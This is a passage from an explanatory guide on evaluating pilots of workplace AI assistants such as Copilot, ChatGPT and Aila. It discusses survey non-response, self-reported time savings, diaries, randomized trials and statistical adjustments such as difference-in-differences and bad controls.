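Raising the response rate can increase the bias. In Norway, offering the best odds of winning a card raised the response rate from 46% to 52%, but the gap between respondents' earlier earnings and the population average also grew, from 18% to 30%. Evaluators can detect bias, however, by offering different rewards to randomly chosen groups. If everyone in a group were equally likely to respond, the groups should give the same answers on average. In Norway, 7.5% of those offered nothing said they had applied for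 unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the best odds, so at least one of those figures was wrong for the population.

### Who took part in the Australian trial

Participants in the Australian government's 2024 Copilot trial nominated themselves or were chosen by their agencies, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA's *Methodological limitations* reports that the trial distributed about 5,765 licenses across 56 agencies. The survey results describe few of the participants, as the ratio of responses to licenses shows.

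| Survey | Responses | Share of licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 1,556 | 27% |
| During the trial | 1,159 | 20% |
| After use | 831 | 14% |
| Both before and after use | 330 | 6% |

The first percentage understates the response rate a little because some agencies joined too late for the survey before use. DTA attributes the later decline to a shorter window for the last survey and to fatigue, since many agencies were also running their own evaluations. Only the answers from the 330 people who responded both before and after use can show how individual opinions changed. Someone who gave up on Copilot in March had little reason to fill in a survey about it in July, so the change among those 330 may look better than the change among all participants.

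DTA's appendix says that selection bias is likely and that two-thirds of those who answered the first survey were already familiar with generative AI. It also says the results may not capture the views of junior staff and may give disproportionate weight to middle managers. The two grades just below senior executive make up 30% of the workforce but supplied 54% of the responses to the post-use survey. IT staff make up 5% of the workforce but supplied 22% of those responses.

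Service delivery staff make up more than a quarter of the workforce but supplied only 4% of the responses after use, or about 33 people. To restore their share, weighting would have to count each of them about six times, which would also magnify any quirks of those 33. Comparing respondents with the workforce also doesn't show at which stage the others dropped out. Agencies may have given service delivery staff few licenses, which they could fix by changing who gets the tool. Or staff who had licenses may not have answered, which agencies could fix by making the survey easier to complete during a shift at a service counter.

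The Digital Transformation Agency also states that its sample was large enough to put overall percentages within a 5% margin of error. A random sample of 831 people would easily achieve this. But *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, explains that a margin of sampling error applies only to surveys that give everyone a known chance of selection, not to opt-in surveys. Because 86% of license holders are missing from the last survey, the worst-case range for any of its percentages is at least 86 points wide.

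### The counts to publish

Jones and colleagues make it easy to trace participants in the Illinois study. They invited 12,459 employees, 4,834 enrolled, and a lottery offered the wellness program to 3,300 of those and assigned the other 1,534 to a control group. A report on an AI pilot can do the same by publishing:

- the number of staff in the institution, the number eligible for the tool, and the rules that excluded the rest
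- the number invited, the number who volunteered and the number whom managers nominated
- the number who received a license by each route, such as volunteering, nomination or random selection
- the number who used the tool at least once, the number who used it in a typical week, and the number who gave up their license or left
- the number who received each survey and the number who returned it, separately for each route and, where logs allow, for users and non-users
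- the number of answers behind each headline figure, including how many people left the question blank or answered "don't know"
- the number who answered both surveys, for any claim about change over time
- a breakdown of the workforce, license holders, users and respondents by grade and type of job

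## Checking what was measured

A pilot's headline figure could mislead because of what the survey asked, even if the pilot accounted for every license and every participant replied. Institutions buy AI assistants to serve people better or more cheaply, and the usual measures differ in how directly they capture that aim. Staff satisfaction is the least direct, followed by staff estimates of the minutes they save, the times they record in a diary or take to complete a set task, and the activity the software logs. The amount and quality of finished work are more direct, and effects on patients, pupils and citizens are the aim itself. Pilots mostly report the less direct measures because surveys are cheap and quick.

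### Satisfaction

A satisfaction score shows whether people want to keep using a tool, which matters because staff won't use a tool they dislike. The British cross-government Copilot trial ran from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Participants rated their satisfaction with Copilot at 7.7 out of 10 on average, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

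These people answered near the end of a trial they knew was temporary. The same survey asked how they would feel about losing Copilot and how many minutes it saved them, so anyone who hoped to keep it had a reason to answer both questions generously. Politeness can also make answers more favorable. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) says that more than 85% of participants in a state government pilot reported a positive experience with ChatGPT. The state had given them live training, weekly office hours and help with their own projects, and they may not have wanted to disappoint the colleagues who helped them.

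People can also be satisfied with a tool that slows them down. In the diaries that the Department for Business and Trade collected, people were satisfied with Copilot at least 74% of the times they used it to generate images. By the department's calculation, they lost about half an hour on average each time. Perhaps they enjoyed making pictures, or thought the pictures were worth the time, but the satisfaction rate is not evidence of efficiency.

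### Minutes saved, from memory

A participant who estimates how many minutes a tool saves per day has to recall what they used it for, imagine how long each task would have taken without it, subtract the time it did take (including corrections), and average the result over days that varied. The imagined time is again a counterfactual, but here each participant supplies their own.

The Government Digital Service recognized that people find it hard to estimate how much time they save, so it asked them to choose a daily range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It received 7,115 responses from a trial with 20,000 licenses. Of the respondents, 17% reported no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day. Like Japan's Digital Agency, it used the midpoints of the ranges to calculate an average. It counted the top range as 60 minutes and got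 an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

Counting "more than an hour" as exactly an hour can only lower the average, but the respondents were more likely to use Copilot than the other license holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while Microsoft's dashboard showed that about 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive license holders saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average saving per license would be about 21 minutes.

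Pennsylvania's figure is higher, but it uses a different unit. The state gave ChatGPT to 175 volunteer employees over a year, and 136 of them gave feedback. In the exit survey, they estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95. The report presents both as daily averages, but the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State Workers* specifies that employees saved 95 minutes on days when they used the tool.

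Participants reported saving 95 minutes on days they used ChatGPT, but 48% of them used it only as the need arose. Someone who saves 95 minutes on two days of a five-day week saves an average of 38 minutes per working day. It is also unclear whether the 95 minutes already account for the 35 minutes employees spent using ChatGPT. If employees subtracted that time, the same work would have taken them 130 minutes without ChatGPT. If they forgot to, the real saving was 60 minutes.

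Another Pennsylvania figure shows how a question can skew answers toward good results. Employees were asked to describe their most helpful uses of ChatGPT, and in 58% of those cases it had cut the working time to under 15 minutes. Their answers are useful to colleagues looking for ideas, but they don't show what typical use is like.

The largest claim is the ten hours a week that the teachers in Northern Ireland reported saving with Gemini. Google, which supplied the tool, lists more than 600 uses that the teachers found for it, including letters to parents and risk assessments for outings, but does not explain how they arrived at ten hours. They may have kept records, chosen from a list of ranges or given a rough impression at the end, and the figure may be for a typical week or a good one.

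People can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. In early 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. The times they recorded for each task showed that AI had made them 19% slower.

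The slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025 and developers who already knew their code very well, and METR's 2026 follow-up pointed toward a speedup. But the trial is still good evidence about human judgment. The developers' reports of how long each task had taken were good enough to compare, but they misjudged the difference AI had made.

### Diaries and DBT's formula

A diary relies less on memory, because people describe one task at a time soon after doing it. For each use of Copilot, DBT asked people how long the task had taken and how long they would have expected it to take without Copilot. It also asked whether they had used the output, and whether they would normally do such a task or had done it only because they had Copilot. It then calculated the time saved on each task.

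If the person used the output and the task was part of their normal work:

saving = estimated time without Copilot − time with Copilot

If the person did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot:

saving = −(time with Copilot)

If an official spends half an hour with Copilot on a summary that would otherwise have taken two hours, the saving is 1.5 hours. If the summary is unusable, the saving is −0.5 hours, because the official has spent half an hour and still has two hours of work to do. The saving is also −0.5 hours if nobody needed a summary and the official made one only because Copilot made it easy.

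The adjustments change the picture a great deal, as some of DBT's averages show (in hours per task):

| Task | Diary entries | Before adjustment | After counting unused outputs as a loss | After also counting extra tasks as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarizing a meeting | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
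| Editing written documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

DBT gives no overall figure, but multiplying its average saving for each kind of task by the number of diary entries and dividing by the 300 respondents gives a rough estimate. The estimated saving is more than four and a half hours per respondent per week before adjustment and about two hours, or 24 to 25 minutes a day, after both adjustments. More than half of the apparent saving came from counting discarded outputs and optional tasks as if they had replaced real work.

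The formula gives optional tasks no value. Notes of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have recorded may be well worth the few minutes they took, but they are a gain in output or quality. An evaluator who wants to claim that gain should look for it directly instead of counting it as time saved.

The adjusted result is close to the 26 minutes of the cross-government trial, but that trial gives it less support than it seems to, because DBT was one of the departments in it and both figures depend on participants' guesses about working without Copilot. DBT warns that people who are very enthusiastic or very critical about AI may have biased the diaries. After checking the 1,424 entries, DBT also left out 13, some because people had entered minutes in the hours field or had lumped several tasks together.

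### Timed tasks

DBT also observed six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot doing short tasks. It timed them and had an analyst score the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
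| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Here nobody had to guess what would have happened without Copilot, and the scores show differences in accuracy that timing alone would miss. The Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate, and someone would have had to spend time fixing them. In Excel, the Copilot users were both slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded a saving of 0.6 hours on data analysis.

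With only eleven participants, one quick or careless person could produce any of these gaps. Copilot was also not randomly assigned, and DBT acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in skill. A larger, randomized comparison would remove those doubts, but the setting would still be artificial. The tasks had to fit into an hour-long session, and participants had to share their screens and think aloud. In their normal work, they could have chosen not to use Copilot for spreadsheets. A timed task measures the tool's effect on that task, but the effect on a working week also depends on how often the task comes up and whether people use the tool for it.

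### What the logs show about time

Microsoft's products record when people open emails, join meetings and edit documents, so researchers can see how people spent their time without asking them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used these records in a randomized trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, Copilot, between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licenses. It agreed to assign at least 50 of them by lottery, with at least two eligible workers for every license in the draw, and to keep those assignments for six months.

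In the May 2025 version of the study, winning a Copilot license reduced the time workers spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. The average before the trial was 11.7 hours. The 1.3-hour estimate includes the roughly 10% of winners who never used Copilot. For workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had won a license, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours.

Time in meetings did not change significantly, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change their email habits on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median worker in the trial had only one close coworker with a Copilot license.

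The tool's novelty doesn't seem to explain the result. The share of license winners using Copilot each week fell from a peak of 55% at the start to about 37% in the last two months, but the reduction in email time appeared in the first month and lasted.

Even with logs, the evaluator must decide what counts as time on email, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the analysis. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, January 2025) reported results from the same experiment when it covered 56 firms. It counted only time spent reading emails, which was 2.8 hours a week without Copilot, and found that a license reduced this by 12 minutes. The May version counts whole sessions in Outlook, which begin when someone opens an email and continue until 15 minutes pass without their opening another. Under that definition, the reduction was about 77 minutes.

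Both can be correct, because sessions include writing replies and the gaps between emails. Someone who glances at a new message every ten minutes all morning has one long session, while someone who reads the same messages together at noon has a short one. The license winners did group their email into fewer sessions, and gained 1.4 hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour without Outlook. That may be a benefit, but it is different from spending less time reading. Work can also move outside what a log records. If someone asks Copilot's chat window what a client wrote instead of opening the email, their time in Outlook falls by more than the time they save.

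### Diaries in both groups

In two trials in English schools, teachers with an AI tool and teachers without it kept diaries of how long they spent preparing lessons. The evaluators compared the two groups, so nobody had to imagine how long preparation would otherwise have taken. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) carried out both trials for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching.

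The newer trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes teaching materials. It involved 464 teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds in 108 schools for ten weeks in the fall of 2025. Teachers randomly assigned to Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, about 49 minutes less than the three hours and 19 minutes spent by the other group, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. The materials they produced were no worse, according to the foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*.

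Use declined during the ten weeks. In the Aila group, 81% tried the tool at least once, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. A saving of a quarter is surprisingly large for so little use. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is one or two lessons, and each would have to save nearly half an hour.

That could happen if teachers used Aila only for lessons they had to plan from scratch. *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?* (Benton, 2025) includes a secondary school teacher's estimate that planning such a lesson usually takes half an hour, and only five to ten minutes with Aila. But teachers knew which group they were in, so some in the Aila group may have recorded their hours slightly in Aila's favor, which random allocation doesn't prevent.

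The trial also shows that people can fail to notice a benefit. Fewer than one in five teachers felt that Aila had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning, but the whole group's diaries showed a saving of nearly an hour a week. An institution that had asked teachers only about felt impact might have abandoned the tool.

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier trial, which tested ChatGPT with 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools for ten weeks in the summer of 2024. Whole schools were randomly assigned to a ChatGPT group or a comparison group. According to NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing science lessons for their eleven- to thirteen-year-olds, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes spent by teachers without it. Use of ChatGPT declined in this trial too. A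 panel of teachers noticed no difference in quality, though Tes reports that the researchers urged caution because the sample of materials was limited.

### Setting the figures side by side

| Source | Work covered | Where the counterfactual comes from | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Northern Ireland) | Everything a teacher does | Not explained | 10 hours |
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | All office work | Participants' impressions | 95 minutes for each day of use |
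| Government Digital Service | All office work | Participants' impressions | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Department for Business and Trade, adjusted | Tasks in the diary | Participants' estimates for each task | About 2 hours |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email sessions | Workers who lost a lottery | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Education Endowment Foundation, Aila | All lesson preparation | Diaries of teachers assigned to work without Aila | 49 minutes |
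| NFER, ChatGPT | Science lessons for two year groups | Diaries of teachers in schools assigned to work without it | 25 minutes |

The savings are smaller toward the bottom of the table, where participants no longer had to imagine how long the work would have taken without the tool. But the rows differ in other ways too, so the gap between them can't be put down to that alone. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial counted only part of their preparation, while those in Northern Ireland could count time saved on any task. Most of the self-reports come from people who chose to use a tool and then to answer a survey, while the trials average over everyone given the tool, including people who ignored it. In the Aila trial, teachers assigned to work without Aila could use other AI tools, so the 49 minutes is what Aila saves beyond whatever else is available. The comparison group in the ChatGPT trial was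 asked to plan without generative AI. The tools and dates also differ.

Aila comes closest to a fair test because there are figures of both kinds for the same product. When Oak launched Aila in 2024, it said that research with around 60 teachers had found a saving of about three and a half hours a week (Booth, *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*). Benton later reported savings of between one and 15 hours from Oak's own survey of users. The trial's 49 minutes is less than a quarter of the launch figure, which is more than the three hours and 19 minutes that teachers without Aila spent on all their planning. Some of the 60 teachers may have had much more planning to do, used Aila much more, or taught older pupils, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

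For the same reason, when teachers are reported to save ten hours a week, readers should ask which tasks took less time. The English primary teachers spent only about a third that long planning each week, so most of the savings would have to come from other work, such as marking and paperwork.

Copilot shows no such clear gap. The civil servants' 26 minutes a day, or two hours and ten minutes a week, falls between the 1.3 hours in Microsoft's logs for all license winners and the 3.6 hours for regular users, and it covers more than email. But the figure in the logs is 12 minutes if one counts only reading time. The randomized evidence therefore neither confirms nor rules out the civil servants' figure.

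This also means there is no standard correction for self-reports. Dividing by four would bring Oak's launch figure for Aila close to the trial result, but would probably reduce the Copilot figure too much. No division could have turned the METR developers' estimate of a 20% saving into the measured 19% loss.

### From minutes to output and quality

Even accurately measured time savings don't show that people got more work done, because they may use the time for something else. Some DBT participants used it for more strategic work, others for training sessions or a walk at lunchtime. A walk may benefit the official and even improve the afternoon's work, but it doesn't clear a backlog. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people in the cross-government trial used the time they saved.

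Officials can also save time without their department producing more. If they draft briefings in half the time but a director must approve each one and can read only three a day, the department will still issue three a day. The work may also move to someone else. If an official saves half an hour by passing on a draft full of small errors, and their manager spends half an hour fixing it, a survey of license holders will record only the saving.

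An institution can check a time saving by predicting its effect on output and looking for that effect. A saving of 26 minutes a day is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. In the invented department, volunteers would finish 12 reports a month without the assistant, and about 12.7 if they put all of the saved time into more reports. The department can look for the extra 0.7 in its filing system if it has a comparison group. If the count stays at 12, either the saving was not real or the officials spent the time on something else, and the department could ask them which.

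Studies that measured output have found little clear evidence that it increased. In the Microsoft experiment, workers who won a license replied to about as many email conversations as those who didn't. They completed slightly more documents, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the workers did not use Word regularly, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. DBT also found no productivity gain, but it collected little data on productivity because measuring it was not a key aim of the evaluation.

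Counts of output can also mislead. Officials can raise the number of reports by splitting one into two, and because an assistant makes writing easier, documents may get longer and take everyone else more time to read. So a pilot that counts output also needs to measure quality, ideally with graders who do not know who used the tool. Users' own opinions are a poor substitute because people who let an error through usually did not notice it.

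### The people served

A tool can make lessons easier to plan but worse for students' learning. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a University of Pennsylvania study of a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. They randomly chose which of 193 teachers received an AI assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, those teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams, and the researchers followed more than 2,800 of the teachers' students (Barshay 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*).

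Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the subject for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower. If motivation follows a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle to about the 46th percentile. Average exam results did not change, but both exam results and confidence fell among students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with, as judged by earlier marks.

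The headline of Barshay's article presupposes that the teachers saved time, but the study's abstract contains no estimate of how much. The trial therefore doesn't show how much time the schools gained in exchange for the lost motivation. It also doesn't explain why motivation fell, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyze the materials. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the assistant's output as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that the assistant used GPT-4o. A newer model might write better material, but that would not help if students miss their own teacher's voice. Teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, so the study did not compare AI with no AI.

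A staff survey would probably have missed the harm. On average, the teachers with the assistant did not change their minds about whether AI helps or hurts learning. Sungu and colleagues found the effect because they asked the students and because the exams came from outside the schools, so a teacher's own grading could not hide a decline.

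## Estimating an effect by comparing users with non-users

In the English school trials, the tool was assigned to teachers at random, so the evaluators could directly compare the diaries of teachers with and without it. Many institutions start thinking about evaluation only after giving the licenses to volunteers. They can still compare users with colleagues who have no license, but they have to adjust statistically for selection bias. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption they cannot confirm from the data.

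### Comparing like with like

In the invented department, 200 volunteers finished 13 reports each in October, and the other 800 officials finished 10 each. Suppose personnel records also show who is experienced.

| | Volunteers | Their average | Others | Their average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 150 | 14 | 200 | 13 | 1 |
| Newer | 50 | 10 | 600 | 9 | 1 |
| Everyone | 200 | 13 | 800 | 10 | 3 |

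Three-quarters of the volunteers are experienced, compared with a quarter of the non-volunteers. Experienced officials finish four more reports than newer ones, whether or not they have the assistant. The difference in experience therefore accounts for two of the volunteers' three extra reports. Among people with the same experience, volunteers finish only one more report than non-volunteers.

With more characteristics than fit in a table, analysts often use regression. They fit an equation that predicts each person's output from their characteristics and from whether they have the tool. Here it would be:

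reports = 9 + 1 × (has the assistant) + 4 × (is experienced)

The number in front of "has the assistant" is the estimated effect.

In matching, analysts pair each volunteer with a similar non-user and average the differences in outcomes. Exact matches are hard to find when there are many characteristics, so analysts often match people on their propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with their characteristics takes part. In the department, this score is 150 out of 350, or 43%, for experienced officials, and 50 out of 650, or 8%, for newer ones.

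Weighting uses the same chances but keeps all the non-users. Each experienced non-user counts as 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75 of a person, and each newer one as 50 ÷ 600 = 0.083. The 800 others then have the same mix of experience as the volunteers, and their average becomes

(150 × 13 + 50 × 9) ÷ 200 = 12

This is the counterfactual that the department could not see, and subtracting it from 13 gives an effect of 1.

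All three methods give the right answer because experience is the only confounder in this example. They rely on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, users would on average have done as well without the assistant as non-users did. Suppose instead that the volunteers were also more ambitious and, even without the assistant, would have finished half a report more than equally experienced colleagues. The assistant's effect would then be only 0.5, but the table would look the same and every method would still give 1.

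The methods also need overlap, which means each kind of person must appear in both groups. If all the department's lawyers had volunteered, an analyst trying to match them would notice that no lawyers were left to pair them with. A regression would still produce a figure, but only if the analyst assumes that the assistant helps lawyers as much as it helps everyone else.

### Choosing what to adjust for

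It is better to start with how people got the tool than to adjust for everything on file. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) points out that how people got the tool can be much easier to account for than everything that affects the outcome. If a department gave out licenses by grade and length of service, those two facts matter more than dozens of others.

Controlling for some variables makes the bias worse. Suppose some officials happened to open the invitation on Monday morning, while others opened it after lunch, when few licenses were left. The time affects who gets a license but has nothing to do with how many reports they write. If an analyst compares only people who opened the invitation at the same time, luck no longer explains who has a license, so ambition explains more of it. The users and non-users in this comparison therefore differ more in ambition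 than the original groups did.

*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) showed that in a simple linear model, adjusting for such a variable multiplies any remaining bias by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the variable's correlation with having the tool. A correlation of 0.6 would make the bias 56% larger. Matching and weighting have the same problem as regression. Adjusting for a real confounder can also increase bias if the confounder strongly predicts who gets the tool but only weakly predicts the outcome. In a simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for such a confounder increased the bias by about 65%.

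Pearl therefore recommends ranking possible controls by how much they matter for the outcome. In most pilots, past output, experience and type of work would rank high, and the time someone clicked a link would rank last.

### What a baseline adds

A baseline is a measurement from before anyone has the tool. People's earlier output is especially valuable because it reflects their skill and ambition, which personnel records don't show. Suppose the department has counts from August as well as October:

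| | August | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| Others | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The others also came back from vacation, but without the assistant, so their improvement can stand in for the seasonal part of the volunteers' improvement:

(13 − 11) − (10 − 9) = 1

This method is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts out the volunteers' existing lead of two reports, whatever caused it. The analyst assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, rather than that they would have been equal. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

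Whether that is plausible depends on why people joined. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show that the assumption holds if people's reasons for joining are unrelated to how their output would have changed anyway. Officials who volunteer because they have always liked new software probably don't violate it, but those who volunteer after a bad month do, because they would probably have recovered without help. If that recovery would have brought the volunteers to 12.5 reports in October, the assistant added only half a report, but the calculation would still give 1. Officials who volunteer because they expect a busy October create the same problem. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) likewise finds that parallel trends are likely to fail when people's decisions depend on past outcomes.

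Records from several earlier months would show whether the volunteers had an unusual dip in August and whether the groups were already drifting apart, but they can't prove that the groups would have stayed parallel in October without the assistant. The estimate also depends on whether improvement is measured in reports or in percentages. The others improved by one report, which is 11%. If the volunteers would also have improved by 11% without the assistant, they would have reached 12.2, and its effect would be 0.8 reports instead of 1.

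An analyst can also control for earlier output by comparing volunteers with non-volunteers who finished the same number of reports in August. This works better when people join because of a bad month, since their matches had a bad month too, than when the two groups have a lasting difference. In that case, a volunteer who had a typical August may be matched with someone who had an unusually good one.

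Hospitals can readily use baselines because their record systems log what clinicians do. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* evaluated a pilot of software that drafts clinical notes from the conversation in an appointment. It compared pilot clinicians with others from July to September 2024, using weighting and adjusting for specialty, years since training, skill with the record system and the baseline value of each outcome. Per appointment, pilot clinicians spent 8.5% (2.4 minutes) less time in the record system and 15.9% (1.8 minutes) less time on notes. After-hours documentation and number of appointments did not differ between the groups. The baseline adjustment makes it unlikely that the time differences arose because pilot clinicians had always been quick with their notes, but they could have arisen because those clinicians were about to become quicker for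 some other reason.

In another hospital study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors used a scribe for 18.2% of 10,344 emergency visits. After adjustment, the researchers estimated that the scribe saved 73 seconds per visit, close to their earlier unadjusted estimate of 65 seconds. They took this as a sign that early adopters' choice of cases had not created the saving. But the similarity shows only that the factors they measured made little difference. If doctors avoided the scribe when they expected a long and awkward note, for reasons not in the records, both estimates would be too high.

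The researchers also ran checks that can reveal hidden bias, including a negative control, which looks for an effect where the tool should have none. If scribe users also appeared faster at something the scribe can't affect, the comparison would be picking up a difference between doctors or patients.

### The comparison at the Department for Work and Pensions

Unlike the other British government Copilot evaluations, the one at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed a large comparison group. In February 2025, more than four months into the trial, DWP surveyed all 3,549 license holders, and 1,716 (48%) responded. In March it surveyed a random sample of 9,300 staff without licenses, selected to match the license holders' grades and business areas, and 2,535 (27%) responded. Because the response rates differed, non-response could have affected the two groups differently. The results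 don't cover frontline staff, such as those in job centers, because they received no licenses.

DWP had no baseline and no usage logs. It asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks, and how satisfied they were with their jobs and the quality of their work on a scale from 1 to 7. It then estimated the gap between the groups nine times, adding one more control each time. These are the main steps:

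| Controls | Time saved (minutes) | Job satisfaction (points) | Quality of work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age and job category | 12 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Also health condition | 11 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Also interest in AI | 19 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Also experience with AI tools | 19 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

DWP used the last row for its headline results. It had committed to this before collecting the data, so it did not pick 19 minutes for being the biggest number. It also published all nine versions, so readers can see how much the results depend on a single control.

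Adjusting for job and demographic characteristics barely changed the results. The two groups were already similar in these respects, partly because of how DWP chose the comparison group. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the time estimate by about 70% and lowered the satisfaction estimate by 13%.

Enthusiasm for AI could explain both changes. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on some tasks even without Copilot, for instance because they like to experiment when searching for information or polishing emails. If so, a comparison that ignores interest in AI would understate the time saved, because the license holders started out slower. Enthusiasts may also be happier in their jobs, in which case the same comparison would overstate Copilot's effect on satisfaction.

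DWP modelled the three outcomes jointly, using seemingly unrelated regression, and says that this strengthened its analysis. The technique allows for the possibility that someone who is unexpectedly satisfied with their job also rates their work unexpectedly highly. This can help when testing several outcomes at once, but it does not correct for selection. When every equation has the same controls and respondents, the technique gives the same coefficients as separate ordinary regressions.

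### Interest in AI as a bad control

DWP's explanation depends on knowing how interested people were before they had Copilot. But the survey asked license holders, after months of use, how interested they had been when they first heard about it. People who came to like Copilot may wrongly remember being keen from the start. DWP acknowledges that using the tool may have influenced these answers.

Economists call a variable a bad control if the treatment may have changed it. Adjusting for such a variable can distort the estimated effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises, as a general rule, against adjusting for variables whose values are determined after treatment.

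Take 100 users and 100 non-users. In both groups, 50 people were keen on AI before the trial and 50 were lukewarm. Without Copilot, keen people spend 70 minutes a day on a task and lukewarm people spend 50. Copilot saves everyone ten minutes, so users average 50 minutes and non-users average 60. The simple comparison is correct. Now suppose that 40 of the lukewarm users have come to like Copilot and say that they were always keen:

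| Recalled interest | Users | Their minutes | Non-users | Their minutes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 90 | 51 | 50 | 70 | 19 |
| Lukewarm | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Averaged over the users, the gap is now 18 minutes. The adjustment has nearly doubled a correct estimate by comparing users who were actually lukewarm with non-users who are slow because they are keen.

The same table would appear if everyone remembered correctly. In that case, 90 of the users really were keen, the users would have averaged 68 minutes without Copilot, and Copilot saves them 18. The unadjusted figure is right under the first explanation, and the adjusted figure is right under DWP's. A survey that asks about interest only afterward can't distinguish between the two explanations.

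Some evidence suggests that users' memories were at least partly reliable. Half of them said they had been extremely interested in getting a license at first, while 77% said they were extremely interested in keeping it, so many did distinguish between their earlier and current feelings. Volunteers were also surely keener than average to begin with. But we can't tell from either fact how much of the increase from 11 to 19 minutes is real.

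Adjusting for interest could also amplify existing bias, as in Pearl's analysis, because interest was strongly related to who had a license. But amplification is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 11 minutes to 19. With a correlation of about 0.48, adjustment would multiply the existing bias by 1.3, which could produce that increase only if the bias were already about 27 minutes. Subtracting that bias from the original 11 minutes would mean that Copilot users lost 16 minutes by using it.

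Leaving interest out is also risky. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, point out that dropping a bad control amounts to assuming that the analysis never needed it. In their study of workers who lost their jobs, occupation was a bad control because losing a job can push people into a different occupation. The estimated loss of earnings was roughly 30% smaller with their methods than with either of the usual approaches, which are to include occupation or to drop it. Copilot's true effect could therefore lie outside the range of 11 to 19 minutes.

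One of their solutions, which works under certain conditions, is to use the variable's value from before the treatment. In September 2024, DWP could have asked both groups how interested they were in AI. If more people applied than there were licenses, it could also have compared license holders with people who applied too late, since both had shown interest by applying.

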